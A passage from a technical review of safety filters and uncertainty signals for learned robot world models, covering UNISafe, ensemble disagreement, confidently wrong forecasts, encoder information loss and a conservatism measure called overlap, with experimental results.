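| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Known failures only | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| Trained only on successful runs | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 14% |
| UNISafe | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |
| UNISafe with total variance | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |
| UNISafe with largest predicted spread | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 39% |
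| UNISafe with density estimate | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 28% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate and raised the success rate, although the arm stalled in 8% of runs. The paper reports that UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but the total-variance version's was slightly lower, at 0.18 against 0.20, a difference within the noise for 1,000 runs. More importantly, the total-variance version stalled in 28% of runs and succeeded less often than the arm with no filter.

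The name "total variance" is misleading, because this version measures the spread of the members' mean forecasts and assumes that every member has the same fixed variance. That spread is a measure of disagreement, as defined earlier. Unlike UNISafe's own measure, it doesn't adjust for how much randomness the members predict. In the marble and vase example, a disagreement of 2 centimetres would count the same for the vase as for the marble, which normally varies that much. This may be why the arm stalled so often.

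The stalls also depended on the policy being filtered. When an imitation-learning policy proposed the actions, UNISafe reduced the failure rate from 0.44 to 0.15 but raised the incompletion rate from 0.04 to 0.28. The filter that used only the labelled failures raised this policy's failure rate to 0.51. Later tests of UNISafe have found both stalls and missed hazards.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy also tested whether a MOPO-style penalty could replace the filter. They trained a policy offline on the same recordings with λ = 0.5 and the same disagreement measure. The policy failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% when they changed the blocks' size, weight and friction. Adding UNISafe reduced these failure rates to 26% and 36%, respectively. Without the penalty, the offline policy did nothing useful, so the penalty helped it learn. But they report only one value of λ, and a stronger penalty might have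 done better.

**Jenga.** The last test used a real robot arm that had to take a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The model learned from 720 recorded runs, only 90 of which were failures. The researchers took 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed and replayed the actions with a filter. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter for known failures.

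The result is strong but narrow. Every replayed sequence had already ended in a collapse, so the experiment didn't measure how often the filter would have spoiled a good run. Any interruption also changes the later movements, so it might prevent a collapse even if the replacement action wasn't especially good. The blocks were always in the same arrangement, apart from small shifts.

UNISafe has to start in a familiar state, because its backup policy is no more reliable in unfamiliar conditions than the model it learned from. It therefore stops the robot if even the backup action has an uncertainty above the threshold. Uncertainty stayed low and the filter kept working when the block was a different colour, but the robot stopped when the camera image changed much more. The calibration does not limit how often the robot will fail.

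### Newer variants

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added a penalty to DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the latent states of a pretrained image encoder. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a latent state and rebuilds it, on the same images as the world model. It rebuilds familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. The planner adds these errors to the distance from the goal:

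cost = distance to goal + w × sum of rebuilding errors

With the best weight for each simulated task, this penalty reduced the final distance from the goal from 0.391 to 0.362 for pushing grains, from 1.394 to 1.014 for moving a rope, and from 9.228 to 5.372 for moving a cloth. A fixed w of 0.25 improved all three, but w = 0.125 made the grain task worse than no penalty. Each result is an average of only five scenes. The autoencoder is also applied only to the predicted states, and UNISafe's car tests showed that a prediction can look familiar even when the situation is not.

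Another approach removes uncertain rollouts from training. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, a 2026 conference paper by Liu, Peng and colleagues, modifies DreamerV3, which trains its policy on rollouts. The modified agent measures how much five small predictors disagree at each step. Disagreement normally grows as a rollout gets longer, so the agent compares each state with the recent average for that step and marks it as suspicious if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations higher. The agent discards any rollout in which at least a quarter of the states are suspicious.

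This agent also receives a reward for visiting states where the predictors disagree, so the same signal makes it avoid uncertain rollouts in training and seek out uncertain situations in practice. In a driving simulator, it covered 502 metres per episode, against 391 for ordinary DreamerV3, but its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 against 2,449. Crash intensity per metre was about the same for both. The filter seems to have improved the agent's driving without making it more careful. Its threshold is also relative to recent rollouts, so if most of them were wrong to a similar degree, few would exceed it.

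UNISafe uses its model's average predicted outcome, so it can underestimate a danger that comes from randomness. Seo and Bajcsy (2026) illustrate this problem in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* with a robot that slides a fried egg onto a plate. The same movement may deliver the egg neatly or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula. Their planner assumes the worst plausible next state for each action, then chooses the action with the best result.

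"Plausible" is hard to define. In one test, a car sometimes turned left when told to turn right. Driving straight past an obstacle was safe whichever way the steering worked. But if the worst case can be any latent state near the forecast, it might include the car swerving into the obstacle even when driving straight, and then no action looks safe. Seo and Bajcsy therefore require the worst case to stay close to the model's forecast distribution and to resemble the training data, with both limits calibrated on held-out runs.

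Compared with a filter that used average forecasts, the new method reduced failures from 11.4% to 3.8% with the unreliable steering, and from 21.8% to 2.1% when random sideways drift replaced the steering fault. Taking the worst of ten sampled forecasts also reduced failures in the drift test, to 3.4%, but it classified 16.2% of safe states as unsafe, against 2.3% for the new method. Seo and Bajcsy report that their filter reduced failures on a real robot arm from 44% to 13%.

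The second limit makes this method almost the reverse of UNISafe, which treats an unfamiliar transition as a failure. This planner instead excludes unfamiliar states from its worst case. That works when the dangerous outcomes appear in the recordings, as flipped eggs might. If no recording shows a vase falling, the planner may exclude that outcome from its worst case as implausible.

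## Models that are confidently wrong

Penalties and safety filters that use ensemble disagreement work only if the predictors disagree where they are wrong. A model is confidently wrong when its forecast is false but the uncertainty signal stays low. This can happen because all the ensemble members make the same mistake, because the model treats an unfamiliar scene as familiar, or because the world has changed in a way the model's inputs don't show.

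### Mistakes that ensemble members share

Suppose five predictors estimate how far a push will move the vase, and each is typically wrong by 2 centimetres. How much they disagree depends on how strongly their errors correlate. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives the relationship for automated judges that score another model's answers, and the same algebra applies to predictors. If each of K members has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected variance of the members' forecasts is

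σ² × (K − 1)/K × (1 − ρ)

The expected squared error of their average forecast is σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]. For the five vase predictors, the square roots of these two quantities are as follows.

| Correlation between errors | Spread of the forecasts (cm) | Typical error of the average (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.79 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 |

As the models' errors become more alike, the spread of their forecasts shrinks while the average forecast gets worse. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* concludes that judges' scores cannot reveal a shared error without some outside reference or further assumptions. For a world model, the next observation can serve as that reference.

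The usual way to build an ensemble tends to produce correlated errors. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared models whose training differed to varying degrees, from new random starting weights up to a different dataset, and found that the more the training differed, the less correlated the errors were. The members of an ordinary ensemble differ in little more than their starting weights and the order of their training data. Giving each member different recordings would help, but then each would learn from less data.

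A mistake shared by every member of an ensemble can also show up as apparent randomness in the event. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, point out that a network trained to predict its own variance learns the size of its typical error, whatever the cause, so the learned variance is roughly the variance of the real noise plus the square of any systematic error. Suppose a push really moves the vase 10 centimetres, give or take 0.3, but every member predicts 12 because training has smoothed over a sharp change in the data. The learned variance is then about 0.09 + 4 = 4.09, while the variance of the members' means is close to zero. These values would suggest that the model understands the push well and that its outcome is very random, when the outcome is almost certain and the model predicts it wrongly. An alarm that uses only the variance of the means, to avoid stopping whenever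 an outcome is random, would not go off.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this on an artificial curve that oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. Their ensemble missed the oscillations, yet its members made similar predictions there, and their noise estimates included the errors. To measure how much forecasts vary when the data varies, they also trained 200 networks, with ten random starts on each of 20 fresh datasets. An ensemble of ten networks trained on a single dataset underestimated that variation. Training each network on a random resample of one dataset did not fully solve the problem.

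They advise treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. For an alarm, high disagreement is therefore a reason for concern, but low disagreement is only weak reassurance. Their tests, on a one-dimensional curve and a small real dataset, demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how large the effect is in a robot's world model.

### Unfamiliar scenes that become familiar ones

The clearest case is Hansen and Wang's model, which reconstructed an unseen maze with walls from a training maze. Its encoder and decoder reproduced images from familiar tasks with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 38.3 decibels (higher is better), but the ratio fell to 17.3 on unseen tasks. An off-the-shelf encoder and decoder, trained on far more video, reached 36.5 on the familiar tasks and 36.6 on the unseen ones. Broader training data therefore seems to prevent much of this failure, although the comparison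 covered only image quality, not predictions or planning.

A model can make the same substitution in the middle of a rollout. In April 2026, Berger and colleagues reported a study of two versions of the recurrent state-space model, one with continuous latent states and one with the categorical states of DreamerV2 and DreamerV3. They trained both on images from four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker move forward. Each task had five training runs of a million steps, with different random seeds. An ensemble of five small predictors estimated the uncertainty.

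To compare the forecasts with the simulator's physics, they trained a decoder to recover the body's joint positions from the latent state. For each run they chose the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar. From each state they generated ten 50-step rollouts, with the trained policy choosing actions from the predicted states. They then replayed the same actions in the simulator and measured how far the predicted body was from the simulated one.

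In rollouts from familiar states, disagreement stayed low while the physical error grew. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high and quickly fell to the familiar level, but the physical error kept growing. An alarm based only on disagreement at the later steps would not have distinguished the two.

Berger and colleagues also tested the model with a new observation at every step, so it only had to predict one step ahead. It stayed accurate from familiar states, and its error from unfamiliar ones shrank as observations came in. The joint decoder is imprecise and could have caused some of the growing error in the rollouts. But the same decoder gave accurate positions when the model had observations, so most of that error probably came from the rollouts themselves.

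The model also systematically overestimated rewards in rollouts without observations, compared with the rewards the simulator gave for the same actions. Its predictions with observations were accurate. Berger and colleagues suggest that rollouts drift towards the parts of the latent space that the training data covers well, which on these tasks appear to be states where the agent does well. A planner that subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward would then overvalue these rollouts, because the penalty shrinks and the predicted reward rises as the forecast gets worse.

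They call this drift an attractor. Their evidence is a set of two-dimensional maps of the latent space, drawn from the best training run on each task, with arrows showing where each step leads. On these maps, a rollout from an unfamiliar state bent towards the main path of familiar movement. They drew the same kind of map for an ensemble that predicts joint positions and velocities directly, on a similar running task. In that model, a rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable and its uncertainty rose along with its error, so an alarm based on uncertainty could have caught it. This agrees with Singh's finding that disagreement ranked errors well across 100 steps in a joint-based model of a four-legged robot.

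Berger and colleagues caution that the maps are qualitative observations, not definitive findings. The contrast with the joint-based model rests on example rollouts from two different simulated cheetahs. Some of the growing physical error may be harmless, since two cheetahs half a stride apart have very different joint positions but run equally fast. However, the overestimated rewards suggest that not all of this error was harmless.

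Vakalis found a similar but less complete pattern in a different kind of model, a set of five predictors trained on the latent states of one frozen image encoder. When the actions resembled those of a trained policy, the predictors' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the prediction error. With random actions the correlation was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. The predicted states were also less spread out than the real ones and moved towards the training data. However, the results did not meet all the criteria Vakalis had set in advance for an attractor, and she does not attribute them to one.

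Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how these models learn their latent states, and that better uncertainty estimates alone would not solve it. They did not test any alternative design.

### A changed world behind familiar inputs

Disagreement depends only on what the predictors learned and what they receive as input. If someone waxes the table overnight and the camera image looks the same, the predictors will make the same forecasts as the day before, with the same disagreement. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers shifted the base joint of a real robot arm by 10 degrees without changing the joint readings. The arm typically missed its targets by 36 to 38 millimetres. Only the images from its wrist camera showed the rotation, which the researchers' method estimated at 10.1 degrees.

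In September 2026, Cao and Bansal tested this kind of change with a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles. In one region of the map, the car moved 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. They trained a DreamerV3 world model on 1,500 runs that did not include the fast region, then added four safety filters.

In the example run, the car entered the fast region at step 10. The ensemble disagreement that UNISafe monitors barely changed and stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the disagreement across the car's positions and headings showed no visible difference between the inside and the outside of the region. The latent prediction error, by contrast, jumped as soon as the car entered, because each new image showed the car further along than the model had forecast.

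Another filter, ACoFi, adjusts its safety threshold by comparing an action's learned safety value with a second estimate computed from the next state. This comparison gave a score of zero for several steps after the car entered the region, and the car crashed. The safety value was learned inside the same wrong world model, so it could be self-consistent and still wrong about the car.

Cao and Bansal base their own filter on the observed error, which sets the radius within which it assumes the worst. Around the next latent state that the model predicts for the proposed action, the filter searches for the state with the lowest safety value:

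 V̄ = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑₜ₊₁‖ ≤ min(qₜ₊₁, q_max)

Here qₜ₊₁ is the radius set from recent errors and q_max is its upper limit. The filter allows the action if V̄ is above a threshold, and otherwise switches to the backup policy.

In the earlier example, the arm had slowed near the vase and had a safety value of 2, meaning it could still stop 2 centimetres short of it. If recent forecasts of its position had missed by 0.5 centimetres, the worst value would be 1.5 and the filter would let the arm continue. If they had missed by 2.5 centimetres, the worst value would be −0.5 and the filter would intervene. Before it has recorded any errors, the filter uses the largest radius, so it starts cautious.

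In the car example, the jump in error widened the radius and lowered V̄, and the backup policy steered the car away in time. This was a single run, chosen to show the blind spot in the other filters.

Cao and Bansal measured success and failure rates in a second simulation, in which a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which failed. To create a mismatch, they either changed the time step between the model's predictions from 0.1 seconds to 0.2 or 0.05, or gave the model images two or four steps old.

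Without an added mismatch, their filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. With a mismatch, it had the highest success rate and failed far less often than ACoFi and a filter that could not adapt. UNISafe failed least, but its disagreement score repeatedly crossed the threshold, so the backup policy kept taking over and the arm often stalled. Cao and Bansal suggest that contact with objects and a larger range of actions make the ensemble more likely to disagree than in the car task.

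Their own filter also stalled more often under the mismatch, which they attribute to a policy that had never learned to resume after an interruption. They argue that these incomplete runs are better than failures, because a failure is irreversible while a stalled robot can still continue. By that standard, UNISafe did best on this test, and their filter's advantage was finishing more tasks.

In the hardware test, a robot arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal trained the model on 500 human-controlled runs, 150 of them failures. For each of three conditions, they then replayed 20 recorded movements that had originally succeeded and 20 that had failed. They repeated these replays with each of the four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

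- **Normal conditions.** All four filters rescued a substantial number of the failing runs.
- **Forceful throw.** The arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan. UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many runs, and the other two rescued few. A jerk like this is an unfamiliar action, so the ensemble disagreed about it.
- **Stale observations.** The model received images that were ten steps old, a delay of two-thirds of a second. The new filter still rescued many runs, and the best of the others rescued half as many.

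In the third condition, the ensemble's forecasts no longer matched what the arm was doing, but they still agreed with one another, probably because old images are still ordinary images. In the example run shown, the prediction error stayed high throughout and rose steeply as the dustpan tipped.

These replays cannot show whether a filter makes the arm stall, which was UNISafe's main weakness in simulation, because the arm followed a fixed recording and no policy had to react to being interrupted. Each filter also had only 20 replays of each kind, so each replay changes a rate by 5 percentage points.

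The new filter reacts to errors that have already occurred, so it would not stop a first surprise that causes harm immediately, unless the radius was already wide. It has no formal guarantee of safety. Searching for the worst state raised the computing time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second. The error also spiked when the tomato bounced in the pan, although the bounce was harmless.

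A small error over the whole latent state can hide a serious mistake. Vakalis tested three world models trained without rewards on the running cheetah task, comparing the predicted and real effects of different actions on the cheetah's speed over five steps. The current speed could be read from the latent state, and the predicted change in the whole latent state pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one (a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 means identical directions). But the part of the predicted change that represented speed pointed in a direction almost unrelated to the real one and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. The speed forecasts were worse than assuming that the actions had no effect. The severe form of this failure did not appear in five models of another design, and on a second task it appeared in only one of three training runs.

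### Predictable from coverage, or not

Hansen and Wang's view that hallucination is predictable from data coverage seems hard to reconcile with disagreement that vanishes as errors grow.

The two studies measured different things. Hansen and Wang compared thousands of rollouts to find which ones were bad, while Berger and colleagues tracked uncertainty and error at each step within a rollout. Disagreement that is high at the first step and normal by the tenth can still identify a rollout as risky, but it is useless for estimating how wrong the forecast has become by step 50. The first study also used 24-frame sequences from familiar tasks, while the second used 50-step rollouts, half of them from unfamiliar states. Both results are compatible with the correlations that Vakalis measured, which were high near the training data and absent away from it.

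An agent can therefore still use disagreement if it checks the start of each rollout and keeps any early warning even when disagreement later falls. UNISafe's safety value does this by keeping the lowest margin along the whole path. Frequent replanning also helps, because each new observation corrects the latent state before the rollout drifts far.

The coverage argument only partly explains the car's failure in the fast region. No training run included the region, and recordings from it would probably have taught the model about the higher speed, which could have prevented the failure. But the car's position, heading and steering were all ordinary, so disagreement within the ensemble did not predict the failure. Hansen and Wang did not test a familiar-looking scene whose dynamics had changed.

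### Checking whether a forecast is possible

In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) propose a detector that does not rely on several predictors agreeing. They take recorded pairs of consecutive latent states, add random noise to the second state, and train a network to use the first state to estimate the correction that would remove the noise. Training requires no world-model forecasts and no labels marking forecasts as right or wrong.

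When the agent gives the network a real forecast, it again estimates a correction, s(ẑₜ₊₁ | zₜ). The size of that correction,

D = ‖s(ẑₜ₊₁ | zₜ)‖²

is the warning signal. A large value means that the predicted state is far from anything likely to follow the current one. The network estimates a separate correction for each patch of the image, so it also indicates where the forecast has gone wrong. It takes about half as much computing as one step of the world model.

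Alrasheed and colleagues tested this on a frozen DINO-WM model in two simulated navigation tasks, counting a forecast as wrong if its error was above the median. The AUROC was 0.80 in a room divided by a wall and 0.69 in a maze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a bell curve fitted to valid states. The network located errors better in the maze than in the room, probably because the maze errors were concentrated in a few patches. Following the estimated corrections reduced the forecast error by 6.4% in the room and 3.0% in the maze. Repeating the correction throughout a rollout in the room reduced the error by 8.2% at the first step but by only 3.5% at the ninth.

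The detector should catch some forecasts that look familiar but could not happen, such as the UNISafe car's jump to a safe place elsewhere, because it checks each forecast against the current state. It is less suited to catching a rollout that drifts a little at every step, since each forecast could follow from the slightly wrong one before it. It learns the old dynamics from old recordings, so it would probably accept a forecast of the car moving at its old speed in the fast region.

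Its weakness with actions is a bigger problem in the vase example. Giving the network the action as an input did not improve detection, and a separate detector that checked only whether the action fitted the predicted change scored 0.49, no better than chance. Alrasheed and colleagues expect actions to matter more in random environments, but both of their tasks were deterministic. If the model wrongly predicts that the gripper will pass the vase without touching it, the predicted image shows an upright vase, like nearly every recorded frame. A detector that ignores the action could easily accept that prediction.

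Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes wrong forecasts look different from valid states, and that this may not hold for other models. They also did not connect the detector to a controller, so they did not test whether acting on its warnings would prevent failures.

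## Safety-relevant detail that the encoder discards

Like most of the warning signals described so far, Alrasheed and colleagues' detector takes latent states as input. If the encoder leaves the vase out of the latent state, none of these signals can react to it.

### Two scenes with one latent state

Suppose the arm is about to move the block to the right. In one scene the vase stands in the gripper's path, and in another it stands at the back of the table. Everything else is the same. No monitor that works from the latent state can handle both scenes correctly if the following premises hold:

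1. The encoder E gives both camera images the same latent state, so E(o₁) = E(o₂).
2. The monitor computes its score only from the latent state and the proposed action, so the score is s(E(o), a).
3. A fixed rule gives the same output for the same inputs, so s(E(o₁), a) = s(E(o₂), a), and both scenes get the same decision.
4. The movement is harmful in the first scene and harmless in the second.

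The monitor must therefore be wrong about one of the scenes. Moving the threshold only changes which one.

The second premise applies to ensemble disagreement between predictors trained on latent states, the safety value that a filter learns, and the detector in *MEND*. It also applies to prediction error, because both of the latent states being compared can lack the vase. A record of past latent states doesn't help if those states are identical too. A check against the camera image is an exception. Zollicoffer and colleagues' agent compares each image with the model's reconstruction of it, so a vase missing from the reconstruction would add to the error, although a small object adds little to an average over the whole image.

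The first premise is the empirical one. Two latent states are rarely exactly the same, but a monitor can't use a difference far smaller than the ordinary noise.

### When a lossy encoder still permits a guarantee

Every useful encoder discards something, and much of it is harmless. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, worked out which losses rule out a safety guarantee. Their simplest example has a state of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, of which the encoder keeps only x₁. True safety is

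h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂

and a negative h means failure. Suppose ℓ is 0.5, x₁ stays at 0, and x₂ grows at a rate of 1 per second. A run that starts with x₂ = 0 stays at h = 1 forever. A run that starts with x₂ = 0.1 has h = 1 − 0.05eᵗ, which falls below zero after 3 seconds. The latent state is 0 throughout both runs, and the model predicts it perfectly, so the prediction error is zero in both.

In one simulation, a cart balanced a pole on a track 4 metres long, and the encoder kept only the pole's angle and rotation speed. Two runs with different cart positions had identical latent states and prediction errors, but one cart ran off the track after 9.0 seconds and the other ran off the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

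A guarantee is impossible in these examples because the hidden quantity leaves no trace in the latent state, keeps growing, and lowers safety without limit. If it did leave a trace, the agent could infer it over time. If it settled down by itself, like water sloshing in a jug that the arm has just put down, it would stay within a known range. If the damage levelled off, the engineers could assume the worst. In the last two cases the guarantee costs a margin:

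h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

Here γ is the largest error of the latent model, L is how steeply the safety score changes across the latent space, and α sets how quickly the filter lets that score fall. D is the "fiber defect", the largest drop in true safety from a reference scene to any other scene with the same latent state. If the vase is anywhere from 2 to 40 centimetres from the gripper across scenes that share a latent state, and the score is based on the 40-centimetre scene, then D is 38 centimetres, and an arm that kept such a margin could hardly move.

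To test whether model error reveals the problem, the researchers trained 60 small encoders for the cart, half of them with an extra loss that made the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. With the extra loss, the average model error was, if anything, higher (1.29 against 0.96), while the median estimate of D fell from 0.803 to 0.032. The estimated margin left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra loss and none of the 29 usable encoders without it. However, 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track, so D indicates how much engineers could guarantee rather than how the system will behave. The encoders also received the true physical state, which an agent with a camera doesn't have.

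### What the camera never recorded

A latent state can lack information because the encoder discarded it or because the sensors never recorded it. A better encoder can fix only the first problem. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied the second problem with a real robot arm.

In one task, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. Kim and colleagues trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, then built a safety filter on each. In 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of them. The researchers call this an estimation gap, because colour images don't show whether the wax is already too hot.

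Mutual information measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about whether the state is safe. Colour images removed 22% of that uncertainty and infrared images removed 80%. A simple classifier was still right 87% of the time on the colour images, so its accuracy made them look much more informative than they were.

In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Colour images showed a spill clearly once it happened, but not whether the bottle held rice beforehand. The researchers call this a prediction gap. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

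For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a model to predict both colour and infrared images from colour images alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. The mutual information was still only 15%, so the colour images contained no more information about the temperature than before. The filter had apparently learned that lifting the pan helps, but not when it is necessary. It intervened earlier and at more varied temperatures than the filter with infrared input.

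For the rice, they used conformal calibration on 50 recorded spills to set the threshold, aiming to miss at most 12% of spills. The colour-only controller then had to refuse any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the controller with a touch sensor refused only at 24% or more. Both let the full bottle pour in 14% of trials. With an empty bottle, the colour-only controller allowed the harmless pour in 18% of trials and the one with touch in 60%. Calibration limited the missed spills, but without touch information the controller still refused most harmless pours.

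### Why training permits the loss

The loss for a joint-embedding model rewards the encoder for making the next latent state easy to predict. Suppose the latent state has one number for the block's position, which the predictor misses by 0.2 on average, and one for the vase's wobble, which it misses by 1.0. The squared errors add up to 0.04 + 1.00 = 1.04. If the encoder instead uses the second number for something fixed, such as the position of a lamp, the total falls to 0.04. The prediction error is now 26 times smaller because the model no longer represents the wobble. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) treats discarding unpredictable detail as a purpose of this design.

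The usual protections against representation collapse don't prevent this. For instance, Maes and colleagues' LeWorldModel adds a term called SIGReg, which pushes the latent states towards a standard bell-curve distribution. This requires the latent states to vary, but the variation doesn't have to depend on the vase.

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, proved that the encoder can lose the most dangerous information in this way. An unstable mode is a direction in which a small disturbance grows unless the controller corrects it, like the tilt of a balanced pole. For linear systems, they proved that a controller working only from the latent state can stabilize the system if and only if the encoder keeps every unstable mode. They then constructed a case in which the training loss reaches its minimum with all of those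 modes gone:

1. Split the physical state into an unstable part and a stable part v, where v depends only on its own past and the action: vₜ₊₁ = Avₜ + Baₜ.
2. Let the encoder output only v, rescaled. The current latent state and the action then determine the next latent state, so the predictor can reach zero error.
3. If v has a bell-curve distribution, the right rescaling makes it a standard one, so SIGReg is at its minimum too.

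Neither term of the loss depends on the unstable part, so training can minimize the loss without restoring that part. This proves that the loss permits the failure, but not that training always leads to it. In tests with a simulated pole on a cart, a standard feedback controller designed from the learned model failed in all ten trials. A planner that searched over action sequences and kept replanning succeeded in all ten with the same kind of model, so the latent state must have kept some information about the tilt.

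Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, found a more severe loss in LeWorldModel. In their task, the agent moves one ball to a target while another bounces by itself. Distances between latent states had a correlation of 0.40 with the bouncing ball's position and −0.0008 with the controlled ball's position. With plans of four steps, the agent reached the target in 1.1% of runs. Training a small network to recover the balls' positions from the latent state raised this to 92.4%. The same addition gained only 2 to 5 percentage points on four standard tasks, so the failure depends heavily on the task.

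### Inverse dynamics and its limit

Toso and colleagues' remedy is inverse dynamics, which means working out the actions from their results. An extra network receives the first and last latent states of a short clip and must reproduce the actions in between. If it reproduces them perfectly, the encoder cannot have dropped any direction in which those actions can move the state, because otherwise two different action sequences would lead to the same latent state and the network could not recover both. The proof covers linear systems, and perfect reproduction requires a latent state with at least as many numbers as the action sequence. In practice, the researchers used inverse dynamics only as an additional training signal.

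With this loss, the feedback controller balanced the pole in all ten trials. A simulated two-legged walker covered 9.15 metres on average, compared with 0.06 and 0.66 for two models trained with SIGReg and 14.43 for a planner that used the simulator's true physics.

Training an encoder with inverse dynamics preserves information about what the agent's actions change, but the encoder can discard hazards the agent doesn't control. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained a model on images of one dot that the actions move and another that moves randomly, and the encoder ignored the random dot. They acknowledge that this bias may discard information needed for other tasks, but "consider this a feature rather than a bug". Ignoring irrelevant motion helps a planner, but a safety monitor may need to detect motion the agent doesn't control, such as a child's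 hand reaching across the table. *CF-JEPA* (2026) describes a variant that divides the latent state into controllable and uncontrollable parts.

### Measuring the overlap

Engineers cannot compute the fiber defect from recorded runs alone, because it requires the true physical state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proposes a measure called the overlap, which needs only recorded actions labelled safe or hazardous. Two recordings almost never have exactly the same latent state, so the method groups similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazardous action.

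Suppose 100 safe actions and 12 hazards fall into three cells.

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 30 | 10 |

The overlap is 60%, from cells B and C. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse at least 60% of the safe actions. To prove this, let cell j hold aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ hazards.

1. To accept no hazard, the filter must refuse every cell where bⱼ is at least 1.
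2. It then refuses all the safe actions in those cells, which is the sum of aⱼ over them.
3. Dividing by the total number of safe actions gives the overlap.

A filter that refuses only those cells reaches the minimum for filters of this kind. The bound doesn't apply to a trained classifier, which can distinguish actions within a cell. The result also depends on cell size, since smaller cells mix fewer safe actions with hazards.

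The researchers tested three ways of building a safety filter in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner pushed a ball to a goal. In each episode, a block stood in one of seven places. The encoders received the two latest camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images showed the block. An action was five consecutive pushes, and it counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. If the filter refused an action, the ball braked. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions.

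- **Planner's latent state.** A classifier on the latent state of an unchanged world model, trained without safety labels.
- **Labels in world-model training.** The same world model, trained from the start to predict the safety labels too. The planner's own model stayed as before.
- **Separate safety encoder.** An additional, smaller encoder trained only on the safety labels.

The researchers calibrated each filter to accept 2% of hazards. They also made 600 pairs of scenes for the table's rows on scene pairs. The two scenes in a pair had the same ball, goal and action, but the block's position made the action hazardous in one and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it refuses the action only in the hazardous scene.

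| | Planner's latent state | Labels in world-model training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs in one cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
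| Incompletions | 61% | 68% | 22% |
| Episodes ending in wall contact | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending in block contact | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The results with the planner's latent state fit the argument about two scenes almost perfectly. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116, so it was wrong about one scene in each pair. The images showed the block, but the encoder had discarded it. Mootz and colleagues had trained this world model with Toso and colleagues' inverse-dynamics loss. Because the block never moves, the network could probably infer how the ball had been pushed without encoding it.

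After calibration, the filter accepted 1.8% of all hazards, as intended, but 15.3% of those caused by the block. The overall rate presumably stayed low because most hazards were walls, and engineers who checked only that rate would have approved the filter.

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. With the filter on the safety encoder, it reached as many goals and avoided most of these contacts. The other two filters led to even fewer wall contacts, largely because the ball often stalled.

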